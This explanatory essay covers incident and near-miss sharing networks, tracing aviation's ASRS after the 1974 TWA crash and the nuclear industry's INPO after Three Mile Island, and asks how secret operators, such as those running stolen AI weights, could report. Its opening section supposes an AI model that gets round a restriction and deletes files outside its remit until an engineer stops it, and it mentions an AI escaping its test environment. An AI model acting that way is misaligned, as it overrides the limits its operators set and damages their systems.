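# Industry-wide sharing of incidents and near misses, and the operators too secret to join

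## Incidents, near misses and operators that cannot be named

Incident sharing means that organisations running similar hazardous systems tell one another about their failures and near misses. Airlines and nuclear utilities have long done this through standing bodies that collect reports from many operators and share the lessons. AI developers have begun to build something similar. Such bodies usually protect people who want to remain anonymous, but they do much less for an organisation that keeps its possession of the system secret.

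A pilot in the United States who misreads a confusing sign while taxiing, sees another aircraft taking off ahead and brakes just short of the runway can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The space agency NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA describes it as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and offers people who report limited immunity from its own penalties. According to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, an ASRS analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail. Staff then remove everything that identifies the sender, return the top strip of the form as proof of filing and destroy the original. The account goes into a public database with its location given as "ZZZ", which the pilots' association AOPA notes is not a real airport.

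A pilot who reports a near miss only has to hide a name, but an organisation that runs a stolen copy of an AI model has to hide the fact that it has the model. If the model got round a restriction during a routine job and started deleting files outside its remit before an engineer stopped it, other operators of similar models would benefit from hearing about it. The organisation would also benefit from learning whether their models had done the same. But even if the report were anonymous, an expert could tell from its description of the model's behaviour that somebody other than the developer has the model, and the developer and the police could start investigating from there.

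### Accidents, incidents, near misses and precursors

An accident is an event that does serious unintended harm, such as a death, the breakup of an aircraft or a reactor meltdown. An incident is an event in which a system did harm or got past a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident or incident but did not. The stolen model caused an incident because it got past a restriction, and this would be true even if the engineer had restored every file. The pilot who stopped short of the runway had a near miss. ASRS takes reports of almost anything that could affect air safety, but its confidential channel excludes accidents and crimes, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*.

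Writers on AI disagree about whether a near miss is an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, drew on more than 18 months of expert deliberation for its definition, according to *Name it to tame it*, a page on its AI site. The 2024 definition, reproduced on the blog beSpacific, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition in the glossary of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is similar. Under both definitions, an AI system that escapes from its test environment but harms nobody has not caused an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as a kind of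 incident, alongside what they call harm events. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025. For sharing between operators, a broken limit has to count even if it causes no harm, because other operators can still learn from the restriction that failed.

Near misses matter because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Both figures come from medicine, and Wei and Heim claim only that near misses in AI may prove similarly valuable if they occur at comparable rates.

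A precursor is an earlier event that shares part of the causal chain of a later accident. If a pilot misreads a sign and has a near miss, and a month later a second crew misreads the same sign and hits a departing aircraft, the near miss was a precursor. The workshop behind the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) used a similar definition, "events in the accident chain", though its organisers acknowledged that some people also include shifts in an organisation's culture. Elsewhere, the book defines a precursor more loosely as an event that would have led to serious consequences had a few conditions been slightly different, which makes it hard to distinguish from a near miss. The stricter definition keeps the two apart, but nobody can be sure that an event was a precursor until the accident has happened, and someone must have both records to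 see the link.

Nuclear regulators cannot wait for the accident, so they estimate how close each event came to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this with a risk model of each plant, following rules that it sets out in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The calculation depends on what happened:

- Something may set off a potentially dangerous sequence, such as a sudden shutdown or a loss of outside power. Analysts then calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the reactor core would have suffered damage given this event and the equipment that failed with it.
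- Equipment may lie broken without anything setting off a sequence. Analysts then calculate how far the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted.

If both apply, they take the higher figure. An event is a precursor if the result reaches one in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it reaches one in a thousand. For events that set off a sequence, the NRC uses a higher threshold at plants where a complete loss of feedwater or of the condenser would itself score above one in a million. This keeps ordinary shutdowns off the list. By these rules, an emergency generator that was unable to start for several weeks can be a precursor even though nobody needed it.

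AI developers have no agreed standard of this kind. Wei and Heim describe incident investigation in AI as immature, without settled methods or categories. So an AI operator trying to tell whether an odd event was a warning will rely heavily on comparing it with events elsewhere.

### The four jobs of a sharing network

A sharing network is a standing arrangement that collects reports from many operators, analyses them and sends the lessons back. Some networks also check that members acted. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* describes the same process, with the stated aim of systematic collection, review, analysis and feedback of operating experience, followed by corrective action. The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN)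 Program Description* (1982) divides the work into eight steps, shared among INPO, the utilities and the equipment makers.

Utilities sent INPO copies of the event reports they already had to file with the NRC. American plants filed about 4,900 of these in 1981. The reports sometimes left out details an analyst needed, so each utility also named a contact to answer questions. When INPO heard of an important event that nobody had posted on its computer message system, it telephoned the utility and asked for an entry. If the utility did not intend to write one, INPO asked permission to post a preliminary notice itself.

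A reviewer went through each report with a checklist. An event was significant if it involved two or more failures in redundant systems or unfolded in a way engineers would not have expected. If the reviewer marked a report as insignificant, a second reviewer checked it, and they closed the file only if both agreed. INPO estimated that 3 to 4% of events would go on to a detailed study of causes and remedies. For a major event, it sent a team to the plant, usually for two to five days, to talk to staff and collect logs and charts. With several thousand reports a year coming from American plants, the NRC considered the initial screening alone too expensive and demanding for any one utility to take on lightly.

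An early notice of each significant event went out to utilities on the message system, and they could comment while the analysis was still under way. If the analysis showed that action was needed, INPO normally issued a longer report with recommendations, marked red, yellow or green for urgency. The recommendations were general, and each utility worked out how they applied to its own equipment.

INPO already visited plants to evaluate them, and it used those visits to check what each utility had done with the recommendations. It also learned from the visits whether its reports were useful.

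Staff at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) send alerts to people who can correct a fault, publish a newsletter and research studies, and keep a database that outsiders can search, according to ASRS's *Program Briefing*. They can warn an airport about a confusing sign, but NASA does not regulate aviation and cannot order anyone to replace it. Wei and Heim think reporters trust NASA partly because it is not the regulator.

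A network can share information through a public channel, which anyone can read, or a members-only channel, which reaches only operators that the network has admitted and identified. The ASRS database is public. INPO sent its notices to its members and participants.

### Hidden reporters, hidden reports and hidden operators

Networks have developed good ways to hide the identity of the person who reports. Wei and Heim sort reporting systems by who can learn that identity. It is not secret in an open system, a limited group knows it in a confidential one, and only the reporter knows it in an anonymous one. Anonymity may make it difficult or impossible for investigators to go back with questions. ASRS uses confidentiality and then de-identification, removing from a report whatever would show who sent it. NASA (2017) states that de-identification covers companies as well as individuals.

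Networks can also keep the report itself confidential. INPO let members copy its programme manual only for use inside their own companies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that AI developers could report to government in confidence, to protect proprietary information, and that agencies could then pass anonymised findings to other developers. The details of what went wrong would stay confidential, although everyone involved would know who the developers are.

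A secret operator is an organisation that cannot let outsiders know it runs the system at all. Many AI companies, by contrast, say little about their training data but are openly known to run models. A secret operator cannot simply adopt the protections used for pilots who are reluctant to report incidents.

Incident-sharing networks tend to start from a list of who runs what, which excludes any organisation that must stay off such a list. INPO kept a file on every nuclear utility with names, telephone numbers, the supplier of each reactor and whether the unit was running, under construction or planned. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear body, generally requires a country to have its own national reporting system before it applies to join the agency's incident system, as Wei and Heim note.

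The other reason is that the content of a report can identify the operator even when names are removed. "ZZZ" hides an airport because the United States has thousands of them, but it would hide nothing if the report described a kind of runway that only one airport in the world had. De-identification requires many operators who could fit the description, and a system that only one known organisation is supposed to have does not meet that condition. Even a fully anonymous form, which conceals the author, would still contain evidence that someone else has the system.

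### How the operator of an AI model could come to be secret

An AI model of the kind now in wide use consists largely of its weights, a file of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether for the public, for customers or inside one organisation. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a task in many steps with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. Agents make incident reports more urgent because they can do damage before anyone reads their output.

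Theft is the simplest way to operate a model in secret. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. Bommasani and colleagues treat protecting unreleased weights, from people inside the company as well as outside it, as a clear priority. They also found it unclear whether leading developers used certain safeguards, including access controls and measures to detect insider threats. People who download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to use, may prefer privacy, but unlike thieves they can admit to having the model without revealing a theft.

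A government could also deploy a model covertly. An intelligence service might obtain the model lawfully, even from the developer, and still need to keep this secret because disclosure would warn the people it is watching. Public surveys of AI risk provide little information about such uses. The World Internet Conference, for example, excludes military applications from its assessment.

A developer might also use a new model internally and tell nobody. The company is known, may belong to a sharing network, and can report what goes wrong with its other models, so it is a secret operator only of the undisclosed one. If that model fails in a new way, a truthful report could reveal that a more capable system exists, perhaps months before the company planned to announce it.

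Covert government use and undisclosed internal models are hard to document. The reasoning about them is based on the situation such operators would be in and does not depend on any known case.

### Readers and members

All three kinds of secret operator can learn from the failures that others publish, but they can neither report their own nor ask questions. Many known AI developers are not much better served at present. According to the discussion of incident data in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), they hold detailed logs of their own systems' failures but lack broad data on failures across the field. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes operational lessons in AI security as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and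 sharing near misses. Unlike secret operators, though, known developers can join better networks as they appear.

A secret operator can read the lessons that a sharing network publishes, but the network can't answer the operator's questions, compare its unusual event with someone else's, send engineers to look at its equipment, or warn it before a lesson is published. It is hard to say how much the operator misses as a result.

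## Aviation's confidential reporting system after the 1974 TWA crash

In 1974 U.S. airlines had no standing arrangement for telling one another about near misses. That autumn, United Airlines warned its own pilots after one of its crews had a near miss. Six weeks after that near miss, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) crew made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died.

### Two crews, one approach

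Both crews were approaching runway 12 at Dulles airport, outside Washington, from the west. Radio beacons gave them direction and distance, but the pilots had to manage their height themselves. Their chart gave a minimum altitude for each stretch. An aircraft could descend to 1,800 feet only after passing a point called Round Hill, because there was high ground before it. The chart's map made this clear, but its side view began closer to the airport and showed only the 1,800 feet.

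The United captain looked at the side view and overlooked the higher minimum on the map. He also believed that the controller's words "cleared for the approach" allowed him to descend at once. After landing safely, the crew reviewed the approach and realised they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out. This account comes from *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. *Early Warning*, a work on confidential reporting, says instead that the crew saw the mountain in good weather and corrected themselves. The NTSB's account is more detailed and closer to the event, so it is probably more reliable.

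The captain's report reached United through an internal programme started that January. Pilots could report without giving their names, and United promised not to punish them. The NTSB did not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) did. United's staff contacted the control tower at Dulles and understood that controllers would in future clear aircraft for this approach about 30 nautical miles out and watch them on radar when they had time. They also showed the chart to several other United pilots, who all read it correctly. United concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its own crews a notice that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude.

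On 1 December the crew of TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles because of high winds at Washington National. When they were 44 nautical miles out, a controller cleared them for the approach without giving a minimum altitude, and the first officer started down immediately. The captain then noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart, but after discussing it with his crew he decided that the clearance allowed them to go lower. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, in Virginia, at about 1,670 feet. Half an hour earlier another airline's captain had received a similar clearance, asked the controller for the minimum altitude and accepted a radar-guided approach instead.

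United did not particularly want to keep its warning secret. Its staff thought the event was one crew's misreading, and the FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe procedures around airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people also kept quiet because they feared punishment.

It is less clear how much the FAA knew. According to NASA, the FAA was notified of the near miss. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, recalled in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA "said it didn't know what to do with the information". The NTSB recorded only the contact with the Dulles tower. Perhaps the later accounts refer to that contact. If so, the local controllers knew, but the people who wrote the national rules may not have.

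A shared warning might not have saved Flight 514. TWA and the US Air Force had already told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret "cleared for the approach", and the NTSB faulted the FAA for failing to act on a problem it had known about for several years. Still, the United case would have given TWA's pilots a real example at a named airport. The captain had the correct minimum altitude in front of him but decided it did not apply, and a notice about another crew making the same mistake could have made him ask the controller.

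### Why pilots would not write to the FAA

The FAA started its own Aviation Safety Reporting Program in the spring of 1975, before the NTSB had finished its report. It offered to waive disciplinary action against people who reported promptly, unless the event involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. But pilots admitting a mistake had to write to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to Connell, the programme had received no reports after six months. William Reynard, an earlier director of ASRS, gave no figure in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, but he described the industry's misgivings about a regulator that both collected the reports and enforced the rules.

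The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself and proposed NASA instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and a group studying human error at its Ames research centre in California had already begun work on an anonymous reporting scheme modelled on a military one. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, about three months after the FAA's programme opened. The FAA would fund the system and provide the immunity, and NASA would run it.

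ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to the summary of that quarter in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA's own attempt had been much less successful, but the change in who received the reports may not be the only reason. Connell also credited James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, with insisting on strong immunity for people who reported.

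Reynard distinguished two kinds of immunity. Use immunity means that the FAA cannot use a report against the person who sent it. Transactional immunity means that the sender escapes a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. He thought a reporting system could conceivably do without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. In 1979 the FAA wrote use immunity into its regulations and narrowed the waiver of penalties. Reynard believed that if the waiver had not been narrowed, it would have collapsed and caused the whole system to fail.

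### From the form to the alert

Anyone may file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. They can use a paper form or a website, but most reports now come from airlines, which forward them from their own internal programmes. NASA's *Supporting Statement* of September 2025 estimated a yearly intake of 107,100 forwarded reports, 18,660 from the website and 240 on paper.

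Suppose a pilot descends below the altitude a controller gave her. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she did it inadvertently;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years;
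- she can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day she learned of it or should have.

An act that was not deliberate does not always count as "inadvertent." Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the NTSB upheld a judge's finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply.

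Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. ASRS staff send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the sender's name on them. Reynard wrote that they also tell the sender, who loses both confidentiality and immunity.

ASRS needs to know who sent each of the remaining reports only until an analyst has finished any phone call to the reporter. The call matters because, according to Reynard, analysts may not check a report with anyone else. NASA returns the stamped identity strip without keeping a copy, so the pilot has the only proof that she filed in time. The FAA and NASA both say that nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality, but they are assessing their own system.

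ASRS can issue an alert about an urgent hazard before it finishes the full analysis. In 2023 it passed on a complaint about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, and the airport replied that it would repaint and enlarge an X marking and move it closer to the runway edge. In February 2026 ASRS issued 36 alerts, roughly one for every 250 reports it received that month.

Only about 7% of reports reached the public database when AOPA spoke to Connell in 2018. Staff select some for CALLBACK, a free monthly bulletin that has printed pilots' accounts of their own mistakes since 1979. Reynard's staff found that they could not safely call any report trivial, because one that looked unimportant alone sometimes pointed to a real problem when they read it beside others.

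Britain started the Confidential Human Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) in 1982. It also protects the identity of people who report, but an independent charity now runs it rather than a government agency.

### What the numbers cannot show

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) records that the monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000 and that the total since 1976 has passed 2.3 million. These counts do not show how often anything goes wrong. To calculate how often pilots misread a clearance, an analyst would also need to know how many misreadings went unreported. The FAA advises against using the reports to work out distributions or trends, and recommends them for finding hazards and precursors that deserve further study.

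The number of reports can fall without flying becoming safer. Air traffic controllers sent 1,689 reports directly to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 2006 and only 56 in 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation. In the meantime, a separate programme for controllers had opened, and it received 7,826 reports in 2011. Total ASRS intake also fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

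Some groups report far more than others. In March 1996, flight attendants, mechanics, the military and others outside the main groups together sent 33 of the 2,568 reports. In February 2026, flight attendants alone sent 1,302 of 8,846, while mechanics sent 260. Flight attendants' reports have probably increased because more of them know about the system or because their airlines now forward their reports automatically, rather than because cabins have become that much more dangerous.

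Each report is also one person's account, and ASRS does not investigate it. The FAA warns that someone who has broken a rule may play down their own part. Pooled airline flight data avoid this weakness because aircraft computers record them whether or not anyone reports a problem, but they do not show what a pilot was thinking. The useful part of the United captain's report was his explanation of why he had descended.

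Nobody knows how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Reynard accepted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen, but thought it reasonable to say that the system had saved lives.

### Could a secret flight file a report?

ASRS hides who made a mistake, but it was never meant to hide that a flight took place. The Dulles controllers had spoken to the United crew and knew which airline they flew for. The waiver of penalties is designed for this kind of openness, since a pilot needs the stamped strip because the FAA may hear about the violation from a controller and question the pilot.

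The FAA invites reports from any person, so its rules do not exclude the crew of a secret flight. NASA's figures for February 2026 include 672 reports from "Military/Other", but do not show how many came from the military or whether any concerned a secret flight. A military pilot on an ordinary, acknowledged flight should have little difficulty filing.

Filing an ASRS report could expose a covert flight. Under the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, a report should include the date, time and location of the incident and the people and aircraft involved. ASRS analysts, many of whom work for a contractor, would read these details before removing any. A crew on a secret government mission could therefore disclose classified information to people not authorized to see it. A drug smuggler would be worse off, because ASRS staff would forward the smuggler's name to the Justice Department.

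Removing the crew's names from a report might not be enough to keep them anonymous. ASRS staff stopped deleting the aircraft's make and model from database records in 1995, and an unusual type could identify the flight.

The crew could avoid some of this problem by leaving out the flight. If they had misread the Dulles chart as the United captain did, one of them could write that the side view omitted the minimum altitude before Round Hill and that pilots might descend too early. ASRS accepts reports of hazards as well as events, and about 42% of its reports don't involve broken rules, according to Connell. The sender would still have to give a name for analysts to call back, but the name alone need not reveal the mission.

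This would work only for hazards that other aircraft also face. If the fault lay in an aircraft that only the secret organisation flew, the crew could hardly describe the fault without describing the aircraft. They would also probably find nothing comparable in the ASRS database, because other crews flying the type could not have reported it to NASA.

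## Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor's manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither warned the other plants that ran the same design. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread the same signs and severely damaged a reactor core. The American nuclear utilities founded INPO later that year.

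### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

The Ohio plant, Davis-Besse, has a pressurised water reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). Such a reactor keeps the water around its fuel under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, keeps that pressure steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens to let steam out and should then close.

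On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor's own water. The reactor water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as it should. But the valve stayed open after the pressure dropped, and the reactor kept losing water.

Operators had no gauge that directly showed how much water covered the fuel, so they relied on the water level in the pressurizer. That level is misleading when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the level rises even though the reactor as a whole is losing water. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which John Kemeny chaired in 1979, the Davis-Besse crew apparently trusted the rising level and wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps that were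 adding water.

About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, the crew closed a second valve, the block valve, and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

Several people saw that the incident could have been much worse. According to an internal B&W memo, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that at full power the water would have dropped below the top of the fuel, with possible damage. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior B&W engineer warned that operators needed more precise instructions. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, also analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and his work went to B&W, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety.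 None of them notified the utilities.

Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at B&W plants before Three Mile Island. B&W did not tell its customers about these failures or highlight them when it trained operators.

### The same signs at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the relief valve on Three Mile Island's second reactor opened and failed to close. A light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the crew saw the water level in the pressurizer rising, feared that the system was filling up completely, and cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and much of the core was out of the water for long periods.

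The commission estimated that the metal tubes enclosing about 90% of the fuel rods failed. It concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had not cut back the pumps. Very little of the most dangerous material got out. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped in the first month, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling system.

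A notice about Davis-Besse would probably have helped this crew more than United's notice would have helped the TWA crew in 1974. The TWA captain already had the correct altitude on his chart, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not know that the pressurizer level could rise during a leak. Their emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until they closed the block valve. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse when its valve stuck, defends them in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

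But a notice would not have changed the misleading light or the control room alarms. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

The Davis-Besse warning got lost without anyone having to hide it. The NRC concentrated on large pipe breaks, even though a 1974 study for its predecessor had found that small leaks were much more likely and could do as much harm. The commission noted that, by the study's figures, people should have expected an accident like the one at Three Mile Island within the more than 400 years of combined operation that American reactors had accumulated. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. According to its report *Three Mile Island* (1980), the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered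 most of them important.

### An institute run by the utilities

The Kemeny commission urged the industry to set and enforce higher standards for itself than the NRC required. The utilities founded INPO in December 1979. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, another industry body, began work on the event-sharing programme SEE-IN shortly after the accident. INPO joined the work in early 1980 and took over management of the programme in 1981. The network also included reactor manufacturers and the firms that designed the plants, so a company in B&W's position would now take part.

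Utilities mailed their event reports to INPO and the NRC at the same time. INPO said this was to avoid waiting for the NRC to process the reports and put them in its public reading room. After Davis-Besse, a warning could reach other plants only if B&W or the NRC chose to send it on. Under the new arrangement, a third organisation, working for the plants themselves, saw every report.

The NRC supported the programme. After the accident, it had required every plant to have a procedure for sharing operating experience from its own and other plants with operators and including it in their training. In Generic Letter 82-04, *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program* (1982), the agency told utilities that they could leave the first sorting of events to INPO but had to make the changes at their own plants themselves. It added that the programme could reach its full potential only if every utility reported its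 events and fixed the problems that INPO found.

### One event goes through SEE-IN

In June 1989, poor drainage near a transformer at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina caused an electrical fault. The maintenance crew put a jumper cable in the wrong place while trying to trace and clear the fault. Two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the utility shut the reactor down, as the NRC requires, to prevent it from becoming unstable. GAO reconstructed what happened next in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

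The checklist that INPO's reviewers applied to a report like this one sorted events into three groups. The 1982 version marked an event as significant if, for example:

- two or more failures had a common cause;
- three or more failures would easily have escaped testing;
- staff made errors because they fundamentally misunderstood how the plant behaved;
- the event could have threatened safety more seriously under different plant conditions.

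The last of these describes Davis-Besse in 1977, when the low power level kept the fuel safe. A middle group covered events that needed more thought, such as a failure that kept the unit shut for ten days or longer, or one that happened more often than engineers would expect. Leaking seals and instruments that had drifted slightly counted as insignificant, but INPO still sent reminders about some of these faults if they looked likely to affect other plants.

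On 27 September 1989, about three months after the event at Brunswick, INPO sent utilities a report that blamed a lack of preventive maintenance. By December, NRC staff had also decided that the industry needed a warning and were drafting one. They dropped it when they learned that INPO's was already out and that INPO was planning a wider report on power losses after poor maintenance at three plants.

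The planned report illustrates a kind of comparison that no single plant could easily have made. According to INPO, an event that called for no action by itself could become important when reviewers compared it with several similar ones. They looked for such patterns in INPO's computer files of past events.

If such a study led to recommendations, INPO put them in one of its colour-coded reports, which also summarised the event and explained why it mattered. INPO advised every utility to have a group of specialists from different fields read the report closely, because a lesson might apply in ways that were not obvious, and to have someone else review the resulting changes later. INPO's visiting teams then checked what the plant had done.

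### Why utilities went along with it

INPO has no legal authority over its members, and it sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. It checks on members mainly through plant evaluations. A team that includes staff from other utilities visits a plant and compares its operation with standards stricter than the NRC's minimum. In 1982 INPO planned to visit each operating plant about every 15 months, according to an agreement with the NRC that accompanies Denton's *Meeting with INPO* (1982). By 1991 GAO put the interval at about 17 months. The written report included the utility's response to every weakness the team found, and the next team followed up on those responses.

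Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO's members complied because a second serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Each utility therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. INPO also graded the plants, and its president showed the grades to the utilities' chief executives at their annual meeting, so an executive whose plant had done badly had to face the people whose business he was endangering.

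Insurance added some pressure. INPO gave its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities sponsored. NEIL covered damage to plants and part of the cost of replacing the electricity lost when a reactor broke down. One study for the Kemeny commission estimated the cost of Three Mile Island at about $1.4 billion in its middle case if the owner repaired the reactor, and two-thirds of that was for replacement power. GAO did not report how NEIL used the evaluations, but the insurer could at least see which plants worried INPO. The companies that insured utilities against claims from the public did not receive the evaluations.

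A utility that ignored INPO still had to satisfy NRC inspectors, who could fine it. From 1990, the NRC required its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluations.

### Did plants become safer?

American plants ran more reliably after Three Mile Island. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reported a reduction in the risk of unplanned outages. Outages are reasonable to count because they often begin with a failed component or a mistake. But they are not the same as accidents, and utilities want to avoid them both for safety and to save the cost of buying replacement power.

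The number of event reports would be a worse measure. Plants filed about 900 in 1973 and more than five times as many in 1981, and INPO attributed most of the increase to stricter reporting rules and more reactors. The NRC changed the rules again in 1983.

It is much harder to show that INPO caused the improvement. SEE-IN was meant to cover every nuclear utility in the country, so there is no similar group of American plants outside it to compare with. A fall in outages after 1979 could have come from INPO or from anything else that changed across the industry around that time.

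In July 1979, five months before the utilities founded INPO, the NRC approved a new office to analyse operating data. The NRC's *Task I.E* records that the agency also had its other offices study events, began exchanging reports with foreign regulators, and issued a new rule on event reporting in July 1983. The agency said it could not quantify the safety benefit of some of this work.

INPO and the NRC also affected each other, which makes it difficult to divide the credit between them. NRC inspectors had been running a special programme to appraise how well utilities managed their plants, with three inspections in the 1979 fiscal year, five in 1980 and 10 in 1981. Some of the inspectors then joined INPO's early evaluations, which they found effective and more comprehensive than their own. The NRC cut its programme to between three and six inspections a year. Around the same time, as Denton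 told his superior at the NRC, the agency held back a planned guide on radiation protection while it spent a year or two judging how well INPO's programme worked. INPO, in turn, would probably have had less influence without the regulator.

Changes of ownership are a weaker explanation for the early gains. Companies that specialised in running reactors bought many plants from local utilities, but mostly from the late 1990s, well over a decade after INPO began work. These sales may have contributed to later improvements.

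Other evidence suggests that sharing lessons did not always prevent failures. On 9 June 1985, Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater, a much more serious version of the failure that had begun its 1977 event. The NRC had recognised a weakness in the plant's backup supply in 1979 and recommended a third pump, but it gave the utility time to study alternatives. An NRC appraisal team inspected the plant in the summer of 1984. Although both the NRC and the utility knew about the weakness, the pump was still missing when a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the backup system.

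The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found similar delays across the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had yet to make. POGO is a campaigning organisation and was criticising the NRC, but one of its examples has held up well. After a pipe break, emergency pumps draw water from a pit under the reactor, and debris can block the pit. POGO reported that this problem had come back four times in the eleven years since the NRC had declared it resolved, and the NRC issued another bulletin about it in 2003.

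David Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, found the same pattern in the NRC's warnings generally. In *Nuclear (Information) Power* (2016), he wrote that very few described anything new. One concerned firing ranges for security guards. In 2005 a stray bullet hit a worker in the leg at one plant, and in 2009 guards at another plant hit buildings inside the security fence. Lochbaum still thought well of the sharing programmes, both the industry's and the NRC's, but he complained that plants found it hard to make a fix last.

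INPO probably made plants safer, because it sent warnings quickly and then checked whether plants had acted on them, which nobody had done for the Davis-Besse warning. How much of the improvement was due to INPO is unknown.

### What INPO keeps from the public

INPO shares its reports with the NRC on condition that the agency does not publish them without INPO's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the NRC's copies of the SEE-IN reports under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the agency refused. In March 1990 a federal district court ruled for the NRC, finding that the agency would work less effectively if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality.

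The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that result in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), holding that commercial information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. This rule does not cover the event reports that utilities must file with the NRC, which are public.

INPO's officials told GAO that publication would make utilities and their staff less candid with its evaluators. They also expected utilities to become defensive and aim only to meet the legal requirements, because the public would read every shortfall against INPO's higher standards as a failure. The worry is plausible and resembles the reason pilots would not write to the FAA in 1975, but INPO benefits from the secrecy. The worry is also stronger for evaluations of named plants than for technical lessons about a valve.

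GAO found that the public was missing some safety information. The NRC had issued about 90 information notices in each of the previous two years, but had dropped about 12 more because INPO had already told the industry. One of the dropped notices concerned Brunswick, and another concerned a type of relief valve with wrongly set nozzles at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had covered the same subject.

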